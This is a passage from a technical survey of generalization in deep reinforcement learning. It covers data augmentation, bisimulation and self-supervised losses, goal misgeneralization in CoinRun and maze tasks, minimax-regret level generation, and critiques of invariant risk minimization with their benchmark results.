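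Here x̃ is the altered image, h is a small prediction network, and "unit" scales a vector to length 1. The formula leaves out a projection applied to both sets of features. φ̄ is a copy of the encoder φ whose weights move 0.5% of the way towards φ's at each update. The loss trains φ to predict the original image's features from the altered image. Giving every image the same features would also minimize this loss, but the agent could then earn very little reward, so the reinforcement learning loss discourages this.

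Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, found a way to avoid the extra loss. They trace the instability to the target. Suppose the network gives the plain image of cell 4 a value of 1 but gives recoloured copies values between 0.5 and 1.5. If training recolours the next image too, the target for the same step right from cell 3 varies between 0.45 and 1.35, even though the reward and the next cell stay the same. Since Q̄ gradually copies Q, the resulting errors also affect later targets.

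Their method, SVEA, computes the target from the plain next image and fits both versions of the present image to it:

y = r + γ · Q̄(x′, a′)

loss = ½ (Q(x, a) − y)² + ½ (Q(x̃, a) − y)²

In the example, the target is now 0.9 every time. The network learns to ignore the wallpaper because the plain and recoloured images of cell 3 have the same target, so there is no need to recolour cell 4 when computing that target. Keeping the plain image in the loss also prevents the altered ones from dominating training. The policy trains only on plain images and gets its robustness from the encoder it shares with the value estimate.

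DrQ's averaging also reduces the noise in the target, but it requires more computation. With random convolution, DrQ needed about six times as much computing time to learn in as few steps as SVEA. Across six alterations and five tasks, SVEA learned in fewer steps than DrQ in 27 of 30 cases.

### New colours and new backgrounds

Hansen and Wang also built the benchmark with easy and hard video settings, the DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark. Agents train in one fixed scene and are then tested with mild or strong colour changes, or with natural video behind the robot. The table shows Hansen and colleagues' results for the strong colour changes and the easy video setting, averaged over five tasks (walking, standing, swinging up a pole, catching a ball in a cup and spinning a finger) with five runs per task.

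| Method | New colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| CURL | 497 | 526 |
| RAD | 568 | 521 |
| DrQ | 603 | 578 |
| SODA, random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA, random overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA, random overlay | 889 | 848 |

These scores date from 2020 and 2021, but the gap between cropping or shifting and the stronger alterations is too large to be due to chance across five runs. The gap grew when Hansen and colleagues replaced the convolutional encoder with a small transformer, with DrQ scoring 94 and SVEA 877 on the walking task with new colours.

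The table also shows that performance depends on how well the alteration matches the test. Random convolution works very well for new colours, but its advantage shrinks with video, which adds shapes and movement that no colour filter produces. The match needn't be close, since overlay does well on both tests even though a blended photograph looks nothing like a recoloured robot. But on the walking task, SODA with overlay fell from 768 in the easy video setting to 381 in the hard one, which removes the ground. RAD scored 56 in the hard setting. Hansen and Wang noticed that the weaker methods tended to rely on cues such as shadows, which correlated with reward in training but could be missing in the test.

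### Do extra losses add anything?

The table includes no bisimulation method, and CURL differs from RAD in more than its loss. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled comparison in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* They gave SAC the same augmented images throughout and added one or more losses that need no human labels, including contrastive losses, image reconstruction, a one-step inverse model, and predictions of reward and next features. They used six Control Suite tasks and ten runs.

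Li and colleagues tested 19 methods that add an extra loss. Eleven failed to beat the same agent with augmentation alone, and some did worse than SAC with no augmentation. They then used an evolutionary search to weight a combination of losses. One combination narrowly beat RAD and none beat DrQ, even though the search that beat RAD had optimized on all six tasks in the final score. On a real robot arm learning to reach for an object, SAC learned nothing useful without augmentation, and cropping alone beat CURL, DrQ and the evolved combination.

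This is strong evidence against adding such losses by default. It is weaker evidence about generalization, because the agents did not encounter new backgrounds and none of the 19 was a bisimulation loss.

Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, did include one, and they put driving videos behind the robots. Their baseline is also simple, but its simplicity is of a different kind. It has no augmentation, and adds two predictions to SAC:

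(φ(x′) − P̂(φ(x), a))² + (r − R̂(P̂(φ(x), a)))²

P̂ predicts the next features, and R̂ predicts the reward from that prediction. Over six tasks and five runs, removing the reward term made the features collapse, because mapping every image to the same point makes the next features trivial to predict. Removing the feature-prediction term lowered performance only slightly. The baseline outperformed Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which makes similar predictions and adds a metric loss. But Tomar and colleagues took DBC's scores from its original paper, and the two methods' transition models differ, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the metric loss. In 2025, Luo and colleagues likewise found that DeepMDP, which makes both predictions but has no metric loss, was a surprisingly strong baseline. They also complain that earlier evaluations, including Tomar and colleagues',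 report conflicting results for the same algorithms.

Tomar and colleagues are sceptical of augmentation too. Flipping or rotating the images gave roughly the baseline's performance, and only cropping did better. They argue that cropping works because the robot is always in the middle of the picture, so a crop cuts away distracting background and never the robot. To test this they moved the robot off-centre, and separately zoomed out. RAD's normalized scores, averaged over running and walking, were:

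| | Standard | Off-centre | Zoomed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Flip | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

They say that cropping "drops drastically", which overstates these numbers. Zooming out also hurt flipping, so part of the drop comes from the robot being smaller. Cropping loses its lead over flipping in both altered settings, as their explanation predicts, but that lead was only 0.07, and the spread in cropping's score in the standard setting was 0.14. The explanation also doesn't cover Laskin and colleagues' result, where hiding the border had almost no effect. Their backgrounds were plain, so there was no distraction for cropping to remove.

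On Atari, Kostrikov and colleagues found that image shifts greatly improved a DQN agent when it had little data. But Li and colleagues, with 20 runs on seven games, found that augmentation lowered the scores of a data-efficient version of Rainbow, an agent that extends DQN. Tomar and colleagues saw the same kind of agent collapse when they added DrQ's augmentations. They suspect the problem is the part of Rainbow that predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average. Whatever the cause, an augmentation can satisfy the condition on Q and still make training fail.

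Adding bisimulation losses to agents trained with augmentation has had mixed results. In the jumping game, a bisimulation loss made the augmented agent worse, but a version that compared actions instead of rewards made it much better, so augmentation alone was not enough there. The original MICo and SimSR losses mostly hurt DrQ-v2, while their 2025 revisions mostly helped it, though only on plain backgrounds.

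### Who decides what is harmless?

Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, agree with Freed and colleagues that augmentation requires someone to know the invariances in advance. Their method learns the invariances with a bisimulation metric that uses the same random numbers for both states being compared. When a state is compared with itself, the policy therefore takes the same action both times and the distance is zero, which DBC's sampled estimate doesn't guarantee. They report that this improved results on the Distracting Control Suite even when added to augmentation. If so, the metric captured something that the hand-chosen augmentations missed.

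Alterations that are safe in image recognition can be wrong for an agent. Flipping a picture of a cat left to right doesn't change its label, but after flipping an image of the corridor without flipping the recorded action, the training data will show that stepping right leads to a coin on the left. Changing colours can cause a similar problem. Suppose a red coin gives a reward of 1 and a blue coin gives 0, and the recolouring can turn either into the other. The same image then has a target of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the best the network can do is predict 0.5 for both coins.

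Recolouring images harms performance in some tasks but not others. Hansen and Wang had a simulated arm push a yellow cube onto a red disc. When tested with new colours, SODA with random convolution scored 1.4, compared with 7.2 for SAC with cropping alone and 18.0 for SODA with overlay. But in a very similar task from Hansen and colleagues, pushing a cube to a red mark, SVEA with random convolution succeeded 48% of the time in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 26% for DrQ. A random filter changes all the colours in an image together, so a mark often still stands out from the table. Recolouring ruins performance only when the agent has to identify particular colours. Laskin and colleagues found that recolouring lowered scores in BigFish, one of the Procgen games, while cropping raised them.

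In practice, researchers often choose augmentations by trial and error. Li and colleagues found that scores first rise and then fall as the crop gets stronger. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) uses greyscale conversion and shuffled colour channels for its version of RAD, a choice made after preliminary experiments. This is reasonable engineering, but it weakens the claim that augmentation is the simple option, because some of the work has moved from the training objective into the search for alterations. The search also requires a way to measure success, and an engineer who doesn't know how the test will differ from training can't tune for that difference.

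Even perfectly chosen augmentations don't determine which goal the agent learns. However many times we repaint the training corridor's wallpaper, the coin stays next to the right-hand wall in every image. From cell 3, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" both earn 0.9 in all of these images, so no loss computed on them can favour either goal. If the coin then moves to cell 1, an agent pursuing the coin still earns 0.9, while an agent pursuing the wall earns nothing, however well both ignore the wallpaper.

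Flipping the images and swapping "left" and "right" in the recorded actions would help, because it would produce episodes in which the coin is in cell 1 and the agent walks left to get it. These episodes are valid because the corridor works the same way in both directions, but nobody would think of adding them without first suspecting that the agent might learn to go right. The flip also adds a level with the coin in a different place, rather than changing only the scenery.

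## Position five: varied training levels settle the goal

When two goals earn the same reward on every training level, as "go to the coin" and "go right" do in the corridor, augmentation adds no evidence about which one the designer wanted. Comparing states and penalizing unstable features don't either, though each may change which goal the agent learns. According to the fifth position, that evidence has to come from different levels, such as corridors with the coin in cell 1.

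Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of this claim while studying how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. If two goals have the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations available for training, then a training method that scores agents only on their behaviour may return an agent with the wrong goal. The probability of that outcome, which the result doesn't give, depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others.

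### Coins, cheese and keys

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced the game CoinRun, a longer and more dangerous version of the corridor. The agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and moving enemies, which kill it on contact. The only reward is a coin at the far right. The designers wanted to know whether agents could play new levels, and for that purpose it didn't matter that the coin was always in the same place.

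Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They reported this in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the paper on goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues.

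The agent did collect some coins. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, a standard agent trained on the same number of levels and steps got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That rate understates the failure, because many coins lie on the agent's route to the right. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and made the coin invisible in some tests. The agent's reward barely changed, so it had been collecting coins mostly by accident.

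Koch and colleagues also modified two other Procgen games. In the first maze task, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they placed it at random, the agent went to the corner instead of the cheese.

In a second maze task, the yellow gem was placed at random during training, so the agent could not rely on a fixed position. When it then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it went to the star in 89% of 102 trials. Calling this a mistake assumes that the designer wanted gems, and nothing in training showed whether colour or shape earned the reward. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

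In the last task, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agent still detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Here, collecting keys was never a perfect proxy, since keys earned nothing by themselves. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this proxy because keys came up more often than rewards.

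### What the CoinRun agent had learned

In CoinRun, neither the agent's policy nor its critic (the output that estimates value) had learned to track the coin. Averaged over 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

The policy and the critic had also learned different proxies for "go to the coin", although they shared a convolutional encoder. The critic had learned "go to the wall" and the policy had learned "go right". Koch and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, so the agent could walk through it. The critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but the policy kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases where the agent reached it.

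### How much variety is enough?

To test the remedy, Koch and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. As this share rose, agents ran past the coin to the end of the level less often. A reader commenting on the researchers' own account of the experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, pointed out that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to cut these failures to about a third. The reader also noted that agents died or got stuck more often, so part of the drop may come from agents that did so before they could show which goal they had. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later described 2% as enough to prevent the problem, which is too strong if a third of the failures remained.

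Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. When they spread coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, on average over ten training runs. It even collected coins in the left half, where it had never seen one during training, which is the best evidence that training levels don't need to cover every test situation. But the coin was at least slightly short of the end in most training levels, so the result doesn't show that a few such levels would be enough.

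Variety can also mean longer episodes. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In test episodes of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

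The short episodes contained evidence about the goal, since apples earned a reward and shields never did. But an agent that overvalued shields lost very little reward in training, so the training signal to correct it was weak.

### Average return and worst regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* turns this observation into a theorem. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal there. In the corridor, levels with the coin in cell 1 are distinguishing. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the return it misses:

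regret(π, θ) = best possible return on θ − return of π on θ

Suppose 2% of training levels have the coin in cell 1. With γ = 0.9, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Return, coin in cell 5 | Return, coin in cell 1 | Average return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Go right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.882 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training only approximately maximizes average return. If it stops within 0.02 of the maximum, it may stop at "go right". The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops within ε of the best average return. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so it loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can return this policy, however badly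 it does once distinguishing levels become common.

The alternative is to minimize the largest regret on any level:

minimize over π the maximum over θ of regret(π, θ)

This objective doesn't include the share of distinguishing levels. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, so it is within ε of optimal under any mix of levels. Conversely, a policy within ε of optimal under every mix has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum.

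In practice, training becomes a game in which an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those levels. If the agent always goes right, the adversary puts the coin in cell 1. If the agent then learns to go left, the adversary moves the coin back to cell 5. The adversary runs out of high-regret levels only when the agent learns to go to the coin wherever it is. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), if such a game reaches equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions, the agent can solve every solvable level.

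Choosing the levels where the agent's return is lowest would not work, because it would favor unsolvable levels, where no agent can earn anything. When the researchers tried this in a maze, about 80% of the adversary's levels had no path to the cheese, compared with 18% of ordinary random levels, and the agents failed even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero on levels where the agent could not do better.

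The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce distinguishing levels, the reward is correct in those levels, and the agent sees enough of the level to know what to do. If the coin were hidden, no policy could have zero regret in every corridor, and the bound would loosen.

### The grid-world experiments

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested these ideas in three small mazes modelled on the earlier tasks. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested agents on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training drew levels at random from the mixture. The last column shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels ordinary training needed to teach the true goal.

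| Task | True goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, agents did well on ordinary levels but achieved the proxy goal on distinguishing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal. The shares in two of the tasks are well above the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun, which suggests no single percentage is safe for every task.

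The researchers compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. *Prioritized level replay* samples random levels, stores those where the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains the agent on them. *ACCEL* also makes altered copies of the stored levels, for instance by adding a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could create more distinguishing levels from those already stored.

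When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL did best when given the true regret, which the researchers computed by finding the best route through each maze. With it, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three tasks, even when only one random level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In the dish task, when distinguishing levels were rarest, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training worked less well than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

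Outside small mazes, the best possible return is usually impossible to compute, so an algorithm has to estimate it. The researchers used the best return the agent had ever achieved on a level as their estimate, and with it ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests task. If the agent could open three chests on a level but has never opened more than one, this estimate compares its current play with one chest instead of three, so the level looks nearly solved even though the agent is missing much of the reward. ACCEL made this worse by copying the wrong levels.

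Estimating regret remains an unsolved problem. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how errors can lead the adversary to overemphasize levels where the agent does badly by chance, or to overlook informative ones. Training a separate agent to play each level optimally gives a more direct estimate, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this requires a lot of computation when learning a task takes many steps.

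The adversary also needs to be able to find or create distinguishing levels. When no training level was distinguishing, neither replay nor the restricted edits could help. ACCEL succeeded even then when the researchers let it move the cheese anywhere, but this worked because somebody had included the cheese's position among the things ACCEL could change.

### What the other programmes can reply

Supporters of the invariance, bisimulation and control programmes can object that designers can't list every proxy in advance. Shah and colleagues describe a case that nobody set up deliberately. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a partner that already knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that chose wrong spheres, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random agent, although it could see its negative rewards. Training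 with a wider range of partners is a sensible remedy, but it's much easier to think of after seeing the failure.

Regret-based training partly answers this objection, because the adversary can find levels on which the agent misses reward without any information about the proxy. But somebody still has to decide what the level generator can vary, and a generator that changes only the background will never reveal that an agent is ignoring the coin. Zhang and colleagues' counterexample showed that the invariance programme has the same weakness.

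The objection about training time is stronger. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, ordinary training in these mazes would include only about 16 such levels among roughly 1.6 million random ones. The regret-based methods took nearly twice as long as ordinary training because they also play levels just to measure regret. That is practical when a run takes 80 minutes on one graphics processor, but less so when each level is a long task for a robot.

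A good representation might therefore be valuable because it lets an agent learn the goal from fewer distinguishing levels. Koch and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across varied environments might help an agent find the true cause of its reward. Invariant risk minimization could plausibly do this because it adds up the average error in each environment. If someone labels the 2% of levels with a moved coin as a separate environment, those levels count as much as the other 98%. But a designer who can pick out those levels may also be able to generate more of them, which would make the invariance penalty unnecessary.

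The dish task offers some indirect evidence. In the main experiments, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When the researchers encoded each position once, even ordinary training became fairly robust at low shares of distinguishing levels. Adding copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. A proxy's prominence in the input can therefore affect how many distinguishing levels an agent needs. However, the researchers knew the dish was the proxy and made it less prominent by hand, whereas a representation loss contains no information about which feature is the proxy. The CoinRun agent is another reason for caution, because its policy and critic learned different proxies from one shared encoder.

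None of these experiments compared representation losses. To support the claim, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without each loss, on the same levels and for the same number of steps. They would raise the share of distinguishing levels from zero and compare the smallest share at which each agent reliably pursues the true goal. They would also have to measure return on ordinary levels and success at the proxy, to rule out incompetence as the reason an agent fails to reach the true goal.

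The comparison would need several kinds of proxy, such as a position, a colour and a useful object like a key. A loss that favours objects over positions would do very well in CoinRun but might not help an agent that hoards keys. The results at a share of zero would be especially informative, since any improvement there would come from the loss's own bias rather than better use of evidence about the goal. The comparison should also include regret-based training, both alone and combined with each loss, because a representation that reduces the required share from 10% to 1% would only match what choosing levels by regret already achieved in the first maze.

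## Do invariance penalties find the causal features?

In the example with x₁ and x₂, invariant risk minimization selected the cause because x₂ was noisier in environment B than in A. Suppose instead that the noise in x₂ has variance 0.1 in both. Its slope is then 0.95 in both, so the penalty doesn't discourage using x₂. The best pooled rule puts a weight of 0.91 on x₂ and 0.09 on x₁, and it is also the best rule in each environment. Invariant risk minimization therefore returns the same rule as pooled training. If the noise in x₂ rises to variance 10 in a new environment, that rule has an error of 8.3, while a rule that uses x₁ alone still has an error of 1.

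Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, for a model with many features, no amount of data can identify the invariant features if the misleading ones relate to the target in the same way in every training environment. The coin poses the same problem, since it is next to the right-hand wall in every training corridor.

Arjovsky and colleagues always required the misleading relation to vary. Researchers have since studied how much variation is enough, and whether the penalty finds the right features even with enough variation.

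### How many environments are enough?

Rosenfeld and colleagues study a classification problem in which each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two sets of hidden features. The invariant features are Gaussian, and their means depend on y in the same way in every environment. The means of the d spurious features depend on y differently in each environment. The encoder receives a one-to-one function of all the features. The setup favors the learner, which has unlimited data and knows which environment each example came from.

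If that function is linear, the outcome depends on the number of training environments, E. When E is greater than d, every linear encoder that satisfies the invariance condition and has any predictive power uses only the invariant features, except in degenerate cases. When E is d or less and the environments' means are linearly independent, some encoder that uses spurious features also satisfies the condition and has lower error than the best invariant predictor, so minimizing the objective favors it.

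For example, suppose two spurious features, u and v, each have noise of variance 1. In environment A their means are 2y and y, where y is the label, and in B they are y and 2y. Neither feature relates to the label in the same way in both environments, but u + v has mean 3y and variance 2 in both. An encoder can therefore keep u + v without violating the condition, and the extra information lowers its error. u + v alone predicts the label correctly 98% of the time in A and B, but only 2% if both means change sign.

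A third training environment in which both means are 2y would rule this out. In that environment u + v has mean 4y, and no other weighting of u and v works in all three. Each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy, so a weighting of d spurious features can satisfy them all until there are more than d environments. Zhou and colleagues derive the same count as a sufficient condition for a regression problem. They add that the environments must differ in enough directions, and that halving the differences between them roughly quadruples the data a learner needs.

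An image can contain hundreds of features that might mislead an agent, but Zhang and colleagues' cheetah experiment had only two background colours. The count does not apply in every setting, though. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove that if inputs take finitely many values and environments vary smoothly with some parameter, almost any two environments are enough for the full invariance condition. Combinations like u + v are then rare coincidences. With limited data, however, a learner can't distinguish an exact coincidence from a near one.

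### Invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear encoders, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost satisfies the penalized objective and still fails. It relies on the fact that, in high dimensions, nearly all examples lie at about the same distance from their environment's mean. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, the square of that distance is a sum of 100 terms that average 1, so the distance is nearly always close to 10. A ball of radius 14 around the mean leaves out at most about four examples in a million.

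The encoder has such a ball around the mean of each training environment. Inside the balls it outputs only the invariant features, and outside them it outputs everything. The classifier on top is the one pooled training would produce. Hardly any training examples fall outside the balls, so the penalty is almost zero, and on those few examples the predictor has a lower error than the invariant predictor. But if a new environment's mean is far enough from the training means, nearly all of its examples fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one trained on the pooled data. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it gets almost every label wrong.

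This construction proves that a bad solution exists, but training may not find it. The encoder has to recognize the training environments and suppress the spurious features only there. That seems contrived, though it is more plausible in reinforcement learning, where agents do memorize their training levels. The construction would also work against other objectives that depend only on training data, so it is not a reason to prefer pooled training. However, it does show that a low penalty does not guarantee extrapolation.

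### The penalty is weaker than the condition

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that occurs even with low-dimensional inputs and an ordinary encoder. They simplify the coloured digits to two inputs, shape and colour, each of which indicates one of two labels. Shape matches the correct label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error for three rules.

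| Rule | Colour 80% right | Colour 75% right | Test, colour 10% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero slope in both environments | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last rule has zero penalty, yet it depends on colour even more than the pooled rule does. The full condition requires the average label to be the same across environments for each value the encoder outputs. The penalty measures only one number per environment, the slope of the error as all predictions are scaled together, and errors can cancel in that number.

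When shape and colour both point to +1, the best prediction is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second, so the rule's prediction of 0.96 is too high in both. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, the best predictions are 0.38 and 0.50, so the rule's prediction of 0.29 is too low. Scaling all predictions up would increase the first error and reduce the second, and these effects cancel exactly in each environment. Adding training environments in which colour is right at least 72% of the time does not change the result, and increasing the penalty weight λ only moves the solution from the pooled rule towards the worse one.

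The penalty did better with neural networks than this analysis predicts. Over 100 runs on real images built to have the same weakness, the penalty and pooled training had about the same test error. On the original coloured digits, the penalty clearly did better. But Kamath and colleagues point out that the original comparison on those digits favoured the penalty, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings using accuracy in the test environment and chose the settings for pooled training arbitrarily.

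A very large λ also causes problems, because samples from different environments never match exactly. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, shifting the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point made the model trained with the strict version of the penalty predict zero for every input. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a similar effect with a related penalty on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy in the new style peaked at a penalty weight of 0.01 and fell sharply at higher weights, as the penalty removed useful information along with the style.

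### The large comparison

Someone therefore has to choose λ, and the choice matters as much as the penalty itself. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets in a testbed called DomainBed. The study held out one environment at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm. It repeated the whole process three times, training 58,000 models in total. Except on the digit datasets, every algorithm used the same pretrained network and the same data augmentation.

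The settings were chosen in several ways, including with held-out data from the training environments and with data from the test environment, which is unavailable in practice. The table gives accuracy in percent for pooled training, the gradient penalty, the penalty on differences between the environments' errors, and CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments.

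| Method | Coloured digits, chosen on training data | Coloured digits, chosen on test data | All seven, chosen on training data | All seven, chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 51.5 | 57.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 52.0 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 66.9 |
| Equal-error penalty | 51.8 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 68.2 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 58.6 | 67.5 | 69.2 |

With realistically chosen settings, both penalties did slightly worse than pooled training on average. Most of the gradient penalty's deficit comes from one dataset, where it scored 33.9 and pooled training scored 40.9. CORAL did better than pooled training, even though it matches feature distributions, the approach that Arjovsky and colleagues had argued against. It led by 1.8 points when the researchers chose settings by leaving out one training environment at a time, although the paper states that no algorithm beat pooled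 training by more than one point. No improvement was statistically significant. Using a larger network added 3.7 points, more than any of the algorithms did.

On the coloured digits, the most informative case, the penalties can beat pooled training by about ten points, but only if someone uses the test environment to choose the settings. The example with x₁ and x₂ shows why. The pooled rule has an error of 0.35 on validation data from A and B, while the invariant rule has an error of 1. Choosing λ by accuracy in the training environments therefore tends to undo whatever the penalty achieves.

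### Were the tests fair?

Pooled training remains the strongest baseline. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites the same pattern in later benchmarks, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. The main dispute now is about what those benchmarks measure.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most domain generalization benchmarks can't show whether a model relies on misleading features. In a fair test, the misleading correlation must reverse, or at least weaken enough, from the training data to the test data. In most popular datasets, models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data. According to the researchers, this pattern disappears when a test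 meets their conditions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the training images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If patients with collapsed lungs also have tubes in the test set, a model can score well by detecting the tube.

Average accuracy can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for subsets on which higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. Some of these subsets covered more than half of the test set. A deliberate search will find some such subsets by chance, but ones that large are hard to explain that way.

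This reply convincingly shows that DomainBed's overall average is weak evidence against invariance penalties, but it does not make the average evidence for them. The correlation does reverse in the coloured digits, and the penalties still needed information from the test environment there.

Zhou and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on three datasets, each with a known misleading feature: the colour of a digit, a person's sex when the task is to recognize blond hair, and the background behind a bird. They varied how much the training environments revealed about this feature. The table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, on the group of images where it did worst.

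| Dataset | Pooled, low diversity | Penalty, low diversity | Pooled, high diversity | Penalty, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54 | 61 | 76 | 84 |
| Blond hair | 76 | 82 | 89 | 90 |
| Birds | 68 | 74 | 84 | 86 |

The penalty helped every time, which makes this the best recent result in its favour. But better data raised pooled training by 13 to 22 points, while the penalty added between 1 and 8. For hair and birds, "high diversity" meant removing the shared bias from the training data, which left less bias for the penalty to correct. In the first row, the low-diversity digit environments didn't differ in how colour related to the label. By Zhou and colleagues' theorem, the penalty could not have identified the invariant features there, so its seven-point gain must have some other cause.

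### Repairs

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) add an information bottleneck, a constraint that limits how much information the features carry. They show that invariance alone is insufficient in classification when the invariant features completely determine the label. If shape always gives the right digit, an encoder that keeps both shape and colour satisfies the invariance condition, because colour adds nothing once shape is known. The classifier on top can still use colour. The bottleneck favours an encoder that drops colour. They prove that adding it fixes important failures, provided the test environments differ from the training ones only in restricted ways. The bottleneck can't help with the fixed coin, because an encoder that drops the coin's position loses no accuracy in training.

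*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) traces the penalty's failures to the step that restricts the classifier to a simple scaling, and proposes a companion principle. A better penalty could solve the problem of cancelling errors but would still depend on how the environments vary. Computation may also be an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues show, under an unproven assumption, that in some problems the data are enough to determine the invariant direction but no efficient algorithm can find it.

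Choosing better environments looks more promising. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a training environment to the coloured digits. When colour was misleading in the same direction as in the original training environments, accuracy in the worst environment stayed far below the median. When the added environment had the reverse correlation, worst-environment accuracy was close to the median across the baseline algorithms. This supports the idea behind invariance, that contrasts between environments reveal which features to trust, but also the rival view that generalization comes mostly from varied training data.

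### What reinforcement learning adds

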